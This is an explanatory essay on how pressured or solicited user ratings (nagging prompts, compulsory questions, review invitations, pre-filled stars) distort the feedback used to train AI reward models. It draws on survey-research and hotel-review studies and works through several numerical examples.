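# User approval given under pressure and its value for training AI

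## How user approval becomes a training signal, and what puts it under pressure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI. Some of the ratings come from paid raters who compare answers, and some come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick one of two answers, while using the product.

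Either group may answer under pressure. An app can repeat its request for a rating until the user gives in, or block the next screen until they respond, and a paid rater can lose money if the employer rejects their rating. The rating may then differ from what the person privately thinks of the answer. Much of the evidence on the size of that difference comes from survey researchers, who have long studied how pressure from an interviewer affects answers.

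### From a click to a trained model

*Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual ways of collecting a rating. A user can give a single answer a thumbs up or down. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Paid raters often compare two answers on a scale. A five-point scale has a middle point for ties, but an eight-point scale has none, so the rater has to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce the rating to "A won" or "B won" before training, so a rater who barely preferred A leaves the same label as one who thought B was terrible.

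*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) documents the full process by which one kind of user approval became a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to give it a heart. Hearts were optional, and only about one message in a thousand received one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each containing an answer, the user's last prompt and up to ten turns of conversation. They labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, and raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%. They then used these examples to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new answer. Their reward model was a small language model that produced a single number, the estimated probability of a heart.

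This number was then used to train the chatbot. The chatbot produced four candidate answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on paid annotators' judgements, also contributed to the scoring. In a live test, a version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version with no such weight, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Training on an optional click that very few users make can therefore noticeably change the answers all users get.

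A zero in that data may come from a user who disliked the answer, one who liked it and moved on, or one who never discovered the heart. Hearts were also more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and users often gave one to say goodbye.

Developers differ in how directly they train on user clicks. OpenAI used thumbs data in training a 2025 update of GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's training of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict users' thumbs ratings, but found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose which answers to keep as training examples.

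### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two answers needs one more step, because "A beat B" is not yet a score for either. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 and, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the basis of the most common type of reward model. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

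If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.4, the gap is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.4 would give the same 75%, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training runs this formula backwards, working out the scores from known choices. The reward model starts with some scores, and each vote then moves them, by more if the formula had given that choice a low probability. If the formula gives A a 75% chance of being chosen, a vote for A widens the gap between the scores with a force of 0.25, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.75. If three in four raters vote for A, these pushes cancel and the gap settles at 1.1. The scores therefore reproduce the share of people who chose A, whatever their reasons.

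Ordinary disagreement makes such labels noisy. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, one of their reward models matched a randomly drawn annotator's judgment about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed. This noise is tolerable because it largely averages out with enough labels. But if pressure moves many raters the same way, the reward model learns the wrong gap between two responses' scores, and more labels only reinforce the error.

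### The kinds of pressure

The mildest pressure is a repeated request, such as a pop-up that returns every few days until the user rates the app. A stronger form is a question the user can't skip, where the "next" button stays grey until they pick something. A service can also require feedback for access, for example by unlocking more messages only after a rating. All of these can push users to respond without favouring a good rating over a bad one.

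Social pressure can push raters towards a particular answer when a bad rating would embarrass them or hurt someone, as when a taxi driver asks for five stars while the passenger is still in the car. The risk of losing pay puts pressure on people who rate for a living. If a platform refuses to pay for answers that differ from the majority's, it makes sense for raters to guess what the majority will say. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists the influence of their workplace as an open question.

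Designers and regulators have their own vocabulary for some of this. A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, sorted 118 examples into five strategies, two of them nagging and forced action. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, later merged ten academic and regulatory lists into one set of definitions, three of which matter for ratings:

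- Nagging means interrupting people again and again during normal use to get an action or decision they do not want to give. A phone app that asks for a review at every launch, and offers "Not now" but never "No", is nagging.
- Forced action means requiring an extra or unrelated step before people can reach a function or go on using it. ISED Canada's *Types of dark patterns*, a government guide for consumers, gives the example of news sites that hide an article until the reader opens an account.
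- Confirmshaming means wording a choice so that declining feels shameful. The Canadian guide describes a discount offer in return for an email address, where the button for refusing reads "No thanks, I like paying full price".

A rating that users cannot skip and a rating they must give to get access both fit the definition of forced action. The 2024 definitions do not depend on the designer's intent, so a well-meaning research team's prompt can also qualify. Loss of pay mostly falls outside these definitions because it works through an employer's rules rather than through interface design.

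### Selection error and reporting error

A set of ratings can misrepresent users in two ways. Selection error is distortion that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not. Reporting error is distortion that arises because people say something other than their private view. (Survey researchers speak of nonresponse error and measurement error; the latter also covers honest slips of memory.)

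Researchers can rarely measure nonresponse and measurement error together. Olson and Kennedy (2006) could do so in *Examination of the Relationship between Nonresponse and Measurement Error* because the University of Maryland held records on the 4,726 former students in their sample, including the two thirds who never completed the survey.

| | Everyone in the sample (records) | Those who answered the question (records) | Those who answered the question (own account) |
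|---|---|---|---|
| Had received a D or F grade | 62.1% | 60.7% | 45.5% |
| Had donated to the university | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% |

In one alumni survey, selection (who responded) shifted the result on bad grades by 1.4 percentage points, and misreporting shifted it by another 15.2. On donations, selection added 11.2 points and misreporting 0.8. People hid what embarrassed them, and those fond of the university were more willing to respond. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* (2011), also based on an alumni survey, found the same pattern, with misreporting generally the larger problem for embarrassing facts and selection for neutral or flattering ones. People who volunteer to rate a chatbot may well resemble the donors, in that those who like it are more willing to respond.

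Pressure usually reduces selection error, because it brings in people who would have stayed silent. But it also increases reporting error, because those people have little wish to answer and may say whatever is quickest or causes the least trouble. Suppose 60 of 100 users like an answer and 40 do not. If 30 of the satisfied users and 10 of the dissatisfied ones volunteer a rating, approval is 75%, which is 15 points too high. If everyone has to rate and 5 of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-up to get rid of the question, approval is 65%, which is closer to the true 60%. If 25 of them do, approval is 85%, and voluntary ratings would have been more accurate.

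The trade-off also appears when researchers remove pressure. The 2011 analysis compared a live telephone interviewer with a recorded voice and a web form, neither of which can show disapproval when someone reports a bad grade. Moving people to the automated versions made some of them drop out, which in some cases cancelled the gain in honesty.

But the trade-off is only a tendency, and the evidence on its strength conflicts. Olson and Kennedy found no sign of it in repeated phone calls. Among alumni who responded within two calls, 65.0% had withdrawn from a course at some point. Once the team had made ten or more calls where needed, the figure was 69.2%, almost the same as in the full sample (69.6%). The people who took ten calls to reach misreported no more than those who answered at once. This may be because the alumni whom nobody had managed to reach outnumbered those who refused by more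 than two to one, and calling again mainly finds people who were out. The extra calls did not make the share of donors among respondents more accurate. It stayed near 38%, compared with a true share of 29%.

*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020), however, reviews the literature and concludes that most earlier work links reluctance to worse answers. In one study it cites, *Nonresponse and measurement error in employment research* (Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann, 2010), hard-to-recruit respondents made the sample more representative but misreported so much that total error rose. Yet when Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann (2014) studied the causes in a large German employment survey, lack of motivation explained only a small part of the misreporting. Late respondents had to remember further back, and they came more often from groups that misreport anyway.

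Bach and colleagues tested directly whether reluctant respondents try to save effort. In some surveys, each "yes" triggers follow-up questions, and respondents learn to say "no" to avoid them. If reluctant people mainly want to finish quickly, they should do this more than others. Across four data sets from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, the researchers found only limited evidence that they do.

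Surveys about voting are the least favourable case for pressing reluctant people to answer. Nonvoters are less willing than voters to take part, and those who do often claim to have voted. According to *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, both errors contribute to a very substantial overall bias. Pressing nonvoters to respond may therefore gain little, since those who then claim to have voted do not correct the bias. Similarly, a dissatisfied user who clicks thumbs-up to get past a prompt does not correct the bias in user feedback.

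### What can stand in for the private view

Nobody can observe a private view directly, so a pressured rating has to be tested against a substitute, the most obvious being a confidential rating. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, used the item count technique, in which some respondents hear a list of activities and say only how many apply to them, while others hear the same list with voting added. The difference between the average counts gives the share who voted. In a national telephone survey, this produced lower turnout than direct questions did, which suggests that some people had claimed votes they never cast. Because the method gives only a group figure, it can reveal inflated approval but can't correct individual labels. Confidential methods also have to work in practice. In *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*,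 Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried a method in which a chance device such as a coin decides what kind of reply a person gives, and found that respondents were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure.

A cheaper way to check whether pressure affected a rating is to ask the same question again once the pressure has gone. However, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, so an answer may change even if pressure had no effect on the first one. A comparison group that rated without pressure both times would show how much change to expect, and only a larger change would suggest that pressure had affected the first rating.

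Questions with a known answer avoid the problem of drift. The Maryland records provided the known answers for grades, and for a chatbot the question could ask for a sum or a date that the developer has checked. If a rater approves a wrong date, anyone can verify the error, but it may be due to ignorance rather than pressure. Lambert points out that in a comparison the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative, so choosing the less wrong of two wrong answers is not a mistake. The larger limitation is that much of what people rate, such as tone or the quality of advice, has no known answer.

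Han and colleagues tested whether users' first-day reactions predicted who would still be active in the second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The reactions therefore carry some information about what users do later. But these are correlations, and a return visit doesn't clearly show that the chatbot was useful. People also come back out of habit or because it flatters them, and someone whose problem it solved on the first day may have no reason to return.

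## Asking once, asking again and steering the answer

Few users give optional ratings such as Meta's hearts, so the result depends heavily on what moves people to give one. In online reviews the usual motive is a strong opinion. Very good and very bad ratings outnumber the ones in between, and a chart of them is often J-shaped, with a small bump at one star and a tall column at five. This excess of extreme ratings among volunteers is called extremity bias. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) collects earlier studies in which extreme ratings made up about two thirds of all reviews on sites where buyers and sellers do not rate each other.

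The obvious remedy is to ask everyone for a rating. Hotels and shops have tried this with hundreds of thousands of customers, and in some cases researchers could compare the reviews with what the same customers had said privately.

### Why people with moderate views stay silent

A J-shaped chart could be an accurate picture of all guests' experiences if most hotel stays really are either wonderful or dreadful. Most researchers suppose instead that people get more out of telling others about an extreme experience. Brandes and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that people with moderate experiences forget to write a review. A guest with an unremarkable stay may mean to write one, put it off, and drop the idea sooner than a guest whose stay was extreme.

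Their model makes this precise. Each day, a guest who is still thinking of writing a review posts one with probability r, and a guest who does not post loses interest with probability φ. Out of N guests, the expected number of reviews on day t is

N × r × [(1 − r)(1 − φ)]^(t − 1)

Suppose 1,000 guests had an extreme stay and 1,000 had a moderate one, and r is 1% for both groups. If 10% of the extreme group and 30% of the moderate group lose interest each day, about 560 extreme and 160 moderate guests remain in the pool on the sixth day, and 78% of that day's reviews are extreme. If a reminder sent that morning brings back everyone who has not yet posted, the pool grows to about 960 extreme and 970 moderate guests, and the share of extreme reviews drops to about half.

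The other explanations predict no such drop. If extreme stays are more common, a reminder will bring in both groups in the same proportions as before. If people with extreme stays are more eager to post, they will still be more eager after the reminder.

Brandes and colleagues tested this with a large European travel site in the summer of 2017. The site emailed travellers their first request for a hotel review one, two, five or nine days after their trip, with the delay chosen at random. This let the researchers compare reviews written the same number of days after a trip by travellers who had received the email and travellers who had not yet received it. The data covered 189,842 bookings, of which 18.6% led to a review. The researchers counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme on the site's scale from 1 to 6.

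On the first day after the trip, 55% of reviews from travellers who had received the email were extreme, compared with 61% from those still waiting for it. Both high and low extreme ratings became less common relative to those in the middle. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the average rating stayed the same in most comparisons.

This is good evidence against the idea that reviews are extreme only because experiences are. It is weaker evidence that forgetting is the cause, because the email also contained a link to the rating form, which could have persuaded lukewarm guests who remembered but couldn't be bothered. Two studies that Brandes and colleagues cite suggest that effort and reward matter. In a laboratory experiment by Lafky (2014), people were more likely to share extreme reviews when reviewing had a cost. When Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon for a review, the reviews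 were less extreme than those that followed a plain reminder.

### Checking reviews against private ratings

Less extreme reviews are not necessarily more accurate. Checking their accuracy requires knowing what customers who didn't post reviews thought. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had that information for 389,789 guests of a large hotel group, all of whom had filled in a satisfaction survey that only the company saw. The group then invited a random quarter of them to publish a review on its website. The rest could still post one there without an invitation.

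About half of the invited guests posted a review, compared with well under 1% of the others. Karaman's estimates imply these chances of posting:

| Private rating (out of 10) | Without an invitation | With an invitation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% | 40-fold |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% | 160-fold |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 100-fold |

Guests with moderate views remained the least likely to post, but the invitation raised their chances the most in proportion, and the mix of reviewers depends on those proportions. To measure how far the reviewers differed from all survey takers, Karaman used a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

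D = −Σ α_s × ln(β_s / α_s)

Here α_s is the share of all survey takers who gave the private rating s, and β_s is the share of reviewers who did. D is zero if the two groups have the same mix of ratings. It was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones. If half of the guests gave one rating and half gave another, a D of 0.078 would mean that one half wrote 69% of the reviews, and a D of 0.016 would mean that it wrote 59%.

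The average rating, however, did not get more accurate. Guests at a typical hotel had a private average of 4.41 out of 5. In Karaman's simulations, the public average was 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone to leave a review and 4.49 if it invited nobody. Without invitations, very unhappy and very happy guests were both overrepresented, and their ratings partly offset each other. Invitations removed most of the excess low ratings but left much of the excess high ones. A developer who tracks only a chatbot's thumbs-up rate, which is also an average, might see no benefit from asking more users even if the raters had become more representative.

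The private ratings that Karaman uses as a baseline also come from volunteers, since only about 2% of guests who received the survey filled it in. These guests had also just agreed to one request, which tends to make people agree to the next, so a company that sends invitations without an earlier request should not expect half of its customers to respond.

Karaman also cites Askalidis and co-authors (2017), who found that solicited reviews are more positive than unsolicited ones. That would make sense if angry customers post unprompted while contented ones need to be asked. But higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since flattery would raise them too.

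### The costs and limits of asking

In 2012 TripAdvisor launched a programme that let hotels ask guests for reviews after their stay. The site labelled these reviews as solicited (HKUST, 2025). In *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and on Expedia, which had no such tool, before and after each hotel joined. If a hotel had simply improved, its ratings should have risen on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone points to the programme. Wang (2026), one of the researchers, says the data covered more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels.

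Hotels that joined received 34.3% more reviews, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. The reviews also became vaguer and 16.9% shorter. Guests who wrote unprompted tended to mention parking, breakfast or internet speed, while those who were asked tended to praise the staff and quality in general terms.

Unprompted reviews also fell by 15.5%, though some of those guests may have used the emailed link instead. To check, Gao and colleagues looked at people who had written unprompted reviews before the programme began, and counted all their later reviews, solicited or not. The total fell by about 30%, which switching to the link cannot explain. Among people whose reviews were mostly unprompted, the total fell by only about 8%. The programme does seem to have put off some volunteers, but the estimated loss depends heavily on how a volunteer is defined.

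The rise in the average rating is odd because random invitations hardly changed it in Karaman's study or the travel-site experiment. Ratings in unprompted reviews barely changed, so most of the rise must have come from the solicited reviews. One likely reason is that hotels had some control over whom they asked. Karaman mentions press reports that hotels using TripAdvisor's service sent requests only to guests they expected to be positive.

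Requests may also fail to bring in ratings where they are most needed. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) studied a South Korean clothing retailer that texted customers on delivery to ask how they liked the product. The retailer stopped each month once it had used up a fixed number of messages, so whether a customer got one depended largely on the date. A message raised the share of orders with a review by 1.1 percentage points on average, but by only 0.4 points for products with no reviews yet. Those products stood to gain the most, because early reviews helped later buyers avoid clothes they would have sent back. Choi and colleagues suspect that people dislike going first. Chatbot ratings are usually private, so this reluctance may not apply to them.

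A request can also affect how people later treat the company that made it. Karaman (2026), in *The asymmetric effects of posting an online review on future spending*, used random invitations to estimate how posting a review affects a customer's later spending. The method divides the difference in average spending between invited and uninvited customers by the difference in the share who posted. If invited customers spent $5 less on average, and the invitation had caused half of them to post, each of those reviews would have reduced the customer's spending by $10.

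Posting a review reduced later spending on average. The most satisfied customers spent as much as before, while dissatisfied reviewers spent less. Among the most loyal customers, spending fell if they were less than perfectly satisfied, even when their review was positive. Invitations are particularly effective at drawing opinions from people with some reservations, and these results suggest that stating those opinions publicly can reduce their later spending.

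The calculation assumes that an invitation affects spending only by getting people to post. If it also annoyed customers who ignored it, the estimate would wrongly count their lost spending as an effect of the reviews. Nordqvist (2026), in *Asking for online reviews can affect what customers spend next*, describes some features of the experiment that make other effects of the invitation less likely. For example, the invitation did not lead to the hotel's booking page, and the company did not use it to decide who received later promotions. It may still have annoyed some customers. Either way, the finding makes return visits harder to use as a check on ratings, because asking for a rating may itself change who comes back.

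### Asking again

Chatbots can ask for a rating after every answer. Hong and O'Brien (2026) studied how repeated rating affects the rater. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service* that they ran eight studies and eight replications with 16,311 participants in total, using games, food, songs, videos and artworks. People who rated repeatedly paid more attention to small differences between experiences. Frequent rating made their enjoyment fall faster when the experiences got worse, and could make improvements more noticeable.

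A more likely explanation for the faster decline than annoyance is that a request for a rating makes people stop and compare the latest experience with earlier ones. Most of the researchers' tests did not support annoyance as the cause, and it would not explain why improvements also stood out more.

This effect changes people's private views, so it can occur even when the same people respond and answer honestly. That distinguishes it from selection and reporting errors. If a chatbot's answers get slightly worse over a long conversation, users who rate each answer may come to like the chatbot less than users who never rate, and their ratings will then misrepresent the other users' experience. The studies were short, and the researchers call for longer ones in more realistic settings.

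The timing of a single request also affects whether people respond. Newswise's *Timing Is Everything* reports on two randomised experiments with over 300,000 customers of online marketplaces. A reminder to review a product straight after buying it can feel like a threat to the customer's freedom and provoke resistance, but customers who get a late reminder may no longer remember the product well. In the travel-site experiment, 20% of travellers wrote a review when the first email came the day after the trip, compared with 17% when it came on the ninth day.

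The two findings are compatible, because the travellers had already finished their holiday when the first email arrived. But chatbot users often have to rate an answer as soon as it appears, before they have run the code or checked the date.

### Steering the answer

Companies can also steer ratings upwards, for example by choosing whom to ask, as some hotels on TripAdvisor reportedly did. An app can similarly ask for ratings when users are likely to be happy. Suppose that 60 of 100 users like a chatbot's answers, but the app asks for a rating only after a user types "thank you". If 50 users do so and 45 of them like the answers, this deliberate selection error raises measured approval from 60% to 90%, even though every rating is sincere.

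Invitations can also change where guests complain. The hotel group in Karaman's 2021 study tested invitations for one week at a random set of hotels before introducing them everywhere. Karaman compared 151 of these hotels with 2,140 of the group's other American hotels. Over the next four months, the hotels that had sent invitations received 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor, perhaps because angry guests had already complained on the group's own website.

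That number should be treated with caution because one-star reviews were rare, a single week of invitations reached few guests at each hotel, and the counts for the other four star ratings showed no clear change. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to any company that gives unhappy users a separate place to complain. If a chatbot sends unhappy users to a support form and everyone else to the thumbs buttons, the thumbs ratings will be more favorable than users' overall opinion.

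Another way to steer the answer is to fill it in beforehand. The hotel group's invitation converted each guest's private score into stars and let the guest change the result, but few did. Of the invited guests who had privately given 2 out of 10, 96% posted the matching one star. Uninvited guests used a form that displayed the hotel's average rating, and only 60% of those with the same private score posted one star, while the rest gave more.

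Karaman attributes this mainly to conformity, meaning that people shift their rating towards the average they can see. The further a guest's own view was from the hotel's average, the more invited and uninvited guests differed. When a guest's view matched the average, the two groups were about equally likely to change their rating, so the filled-in stars cannot explain the whole gap.

Uninvited reviewers included too many angry guests, and conformity to the visible average led some of them to soften their ratings. In Karaman's simulations, this reporting error offset part of the selection error and cut the divergence from 0.066 to 0.033. That helps a traveller who wants an overall picture of the hotel, but it would not help a reward model, which would still receive the wrong labels for particular answers.

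The pre-filled stars came from the guest's own survey, so the public rating mostly reflected the guest's private opinion. But the conversion rounded up, so a private 7 out of 10 became four stars. Karaman left such scores out of the analysis of rating changes because invited guests were likely to accept the rounded figure out of inertia. A form that started everyone at five stars could exploit the same inertia.

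Companies can also pay for ratings, and the effect depends on what they pay for. Airbnb offered guests a coupon for leaving a review, whatever they wrote. According to Choi and colleagues, this produced additional reviews that were more negative, which suggests it reached people the voluntary system had missed. The coupon did not increase sales.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Cash-back offers for positive reviews brought more responses but fewer repeat purchases*, describes a field experiment by Geran Tian in which a peach seller offered some of its 799 customers money back for a favourable review. Larger rebates brought in more reviews, but customers who received an offer were less likely to buy again than customers who received none. They may have resented the offer, or taken it as a sign that the peaches would not get good reviews without it.

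## Questions that cannot be skipped

Customers could ignore every request described so far, but many online forms require an answer to every question, which survey researchers call forced answering. Most survey software offers this as an option, and researchers usually turn it on to avoid gaps in their data. *Interlinked relationship between e-cigarette use and physical activity behaviour*, a study of Malaysian university students, made every question in its 20-minute questionnaire compulsory. The researchers accepted that some students might pick arbitrary answers to move on, but cited earlier work that found forced answering does little harm when a form is short, easy and relevant.

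Few questions are shorter or easier to answer than a request for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Whether it is harmless to make answering compulsory depends on what people do when they would rather not answer.

### Four ways to get past a compulsory question

A user who cannot skip a question about a chatbot's answer, but has no opinion or does not want to share one, can leave, click at random, give whichever response takes the least effort, or lie. *Internet trials*, a study of people's experiences with online trials, found that most participants accepted compulsory questions if they could still opt out with a choice such as "N/A". They imagined they would pick a false answer or stop taking part if a question had no suitable one.

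Random clicks and easy answers are both forms of satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer to save effort. People put less thought into their answers when they are less motivated. The easiest reply to "Was this answer helpful?" is often yes. The Pew Research Center has measured acquiescence, the tendency to say yes or agree whatever the question, among people who take surveys for money. Random clicking pulls a thumbs-up rate towards 50%, while acquiescence pulls it towards 100%.

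Reactance is resistance to a demand because it limits one's freedom. People who feel it want their freedom back, and closing the form is the surest way to get it. *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (Décieux, Mergener and colleagues, 2015) links reactance to satisficing, because annoyance at the demand lowers motivation and unmotivated people answer carelessly. Reactance and satisficing can still have opposite effects on a rating. A tired user may click thumbs-up because it is quick, while a resentful one may click thumbs-down on a good answer. A shorter prompt would help the first user but not the second, who objects to having no choice.

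### What the experiments found

*Forced-response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007) compared compulsory and optional versions of a questionnaire on the University of Vienna's student server. According to Décieux and colleagues, 64.1% of people dropped out when they had to answer and 18.6% when answering was optional. This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

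Later experiments randomly assigned people to versions and found much smaller effects on dropout. Decieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Higher response rates at the expense of validity?*, surveyed 1,056 students and staff at two universities in Trier, Germany, about crime and a famous tax-evasion case. A third of them could skip questions, a third had to answer, and a third had to answer but could choose "not specified". One question asked about the respondent's own offences.

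| | Could skip | Had to answer | Had to answer, but could decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 15.9% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Of those who finished: admitted an offence | 26.4% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| Denied any offence | 72.3% | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| Gave no answer | 1.4% | – | 6.2% |

Requiring answers did not change how many people dropped out, but it did change when they dropped out. It may also have changed what they reported. The denial rate was 8 percentage points higher among people who had to answer, and a standard test on these counts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

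The researchers attribute the gap to people who, unable to leave the question blank, said "no" to avoid incriminating themselves. That can account for only part of it. In the first group, 1.4% left the question blank, so even if all such people said "no" when forced to answer, denials would rise by only 1.4 points. If the rest of the gap is real, it must come mostly from people who would have admitted an offence on an optional form. Forcing an answer would then lead people who would have answered honestly to give false answers, which is a more serious problem than a few false answers from people who wanted to skip.

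The same team then emailed a survey on relationships and sex to about 20,000 students at two German universities. It had roughly 100 questions and offered no reward. Each of the 625 students who took part got one of the same three versions. Again, the dropout rates did not differ significantly: 13.7% for those who could skip questions, 14.1% for those who had to answer, and 9.0% for those who had to answer but could decline.

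However, participants in this experiment did not learn that questions were compulsory until they tried to skip one. Décieux and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 80 people who had tried to do so and received an error message. Of these, 35% dropped out, compared with 9% of those who had not seen the message. The researchers concluded that forcing people to answer does drive them away.

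This conclusion does not follow, because people were not randomly assigned to try skipping. The percentages imply that about 29 of the 205 people with compulsory questions dropped out, and that 28 of those 29 had seen the error message. About 30 of the 219 people who could skip freely also dropped out. Those who left after seeing the error message therefore seem to be people who would have left anyway, since people who skip questions are probably also quicker to abandon a survey.

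The survey also included instructions such as "please click 'partially agree'" to catch people who were not reading. About 10% of those who had to answer failed at least one of these checks, no more than in the other groups, so there was no sign of random clicking. But four in five respondents said they found the survey interesting, and a dull one might produce more careless answers.

### Testing whether reactance explains the damage

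Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate these findings and identify their psychological cause. Forcing people to answer increased both reactance and dropout, and it shortened their free-text answers. *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*, a 2017 conference poster by Sischka, Mergener and colleagues, gives detailed numbers for a similar experiment with 914 German students. This time, one group read at the start that they had to answer each question to reach the next page, and the other read that they could skip any question. A button let people quit at any point and took them to a few final questions, including how angry the questionnaire had made them.

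At any given point in the survey, people who had to answer were 47% more likely to quit than people who could skip questions, with a margin of error from 2% to 111%. Overall, 13% dropped out, which means roughly 15% of those who had to answer and 11% of those who didn't, if the groups were about equal in size. Typed answers averaged 74 characters when optional and 54 when compulsory, and the share of meaningless ones rose from 0.8% to 3.6%.

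To test the role of reactance, the researchers multiplied two estimates. Forcing answers raised reactance by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of reactance raised the log-odds of dropping out by 1.20. The product is 0.12, and exp(0.12) is about 1.13, so the reactance caused by forcing answers raised the odds of dropping out by about 13%. This is a modest part of the estimated effect. The rest was larger, but its estimate was so imprecise that the true value could have been zero.

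Even the 13% is open to doubt. People rated their anger after they had quit or finished, and someone who has just walked out of a survey may justify leaving by calling it annoying. The link between reactance and dropping out was also only a correlation, because the experiment randomised the rule and not people's anger.

The evidence that forced answering leads people to lie is weaker still. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2017), in *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, analysed the same 914 people and found no overall relationship between forcing and admitted dishonesty. In their model, reactance did increase the odds of a false answer by 4%, but they also list a correlation of zero between reactance and dishonesty, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. There is better evidence that forcing makes answers shorter and emptier.

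### Why other researchers found no harm

Albaum, Roster and colleagues (2010, *Designing web surveys in marketing research*) ran a field experiment with members of the general US population and found no evidence that forced answering lowered completion rates. Adding a "prefer not to answer" option made no difference to completion either.

Their topics were fairly innocuous, while the German surveys asked about crime and sex. That difference may not explain why forcing answers drove people away only in the German surveys, because Roster, Albaum and Smith (2014) varied the sensitivity of the topic in the United States and Hong Kong and still found that forcing had no effect on dropout.

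Décieux and colleagues instead suggest an explanation based on the participants. The American studies used panels, whose members earn points or other rewards for completing surveys and so have a reason to stay, while a student who clicks a link in an email loses nothing by leaving. This explanation fits the Vienna result and the 914-student experiment. It does not explain why the unpaid survey of 625 students found no overall difference, but most people in that survey never learned that the questions were compulsory. Dropout did rise where everyone saw the rule stated on the form.

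The disagreement is partly about what to count. A study that records only completion will miss people who finish but give shorter answers or a false "no". According to Décieux and colleagues, Albaum's team compared the content of answers and found no differences, which is reassuring for bland topics. For panels in general, a high completion rate is weak evidence of good answers. Birnbaum (2021), in *Advanced Training in Web-Based Psychology Research*, notes the concern that people who stay in a study only for the money may respond at random.

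People who rely on a chatbot for work are like panel members in that they also lose something by leaving. If a developer makes ratings compulsory and few users quit, it may only be because they need the product, and their ratings could still be careless. On the other hand, most chatbot answers are no more embarrassing to rate than a consumer product, and a one-click rating leaves little room for the loss of detail that the German team found in typed answers. But nobody in these surveys had to answer the same question dozens of times a day.

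### How dropout filters opinion

If annoyed users leave rather than answer a compulsory rating prompt, the ratings overstate how satisfied users are as a whole. The prompt then creates the selection error it was supposed to remove. This error is easy to overlook because every rating form in the data is complete.

Equal dropout rates do not make two groups comparable. Birnbaum points out that dropout can still make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Suppose a developer tests a new version of a chatbot against the old one, with 1,000 users each and a compulsory rating. The new version is slightly worse, and its failures are more infuriating.

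| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answers | 600 | 550 |
| Users who dislike them | 400 | 450 |
| Satisfied users who leave without rating | 120 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied users who leave without rating | 80 | 200 |
| Approval among those who rate | 480 of 800 (60%) | 550 of 800 (69%) |

Both versions lose 20% of their users, and everyone who stays rates honestly. Yet the worse version appears to win by nine points. The general rule is

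measured odds of approval = true odds × (s / d)

where s is the share of satisfied users who stay and d is the share of dissatisfied users who stay. For the new version, the true odds are 550/450, or 1.22. All of the satisfied users stay and 56% of the dissatisfied ones do, so s/d is 1.8. The measured odds are 2.2, which corresponds to 69%. Approval is accurate only if s and d are equal, however many people leave.

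A developer who counts the departures can at least see how uncertain the result is. True approval of the new version is 55% if all 200 people who left it disliked it, and 75% if they all liked it. The same calculation for the old version gives a range of 48% to 68%. The ranges overlap, so the developer cannot tell from these ratings which version users prefer.

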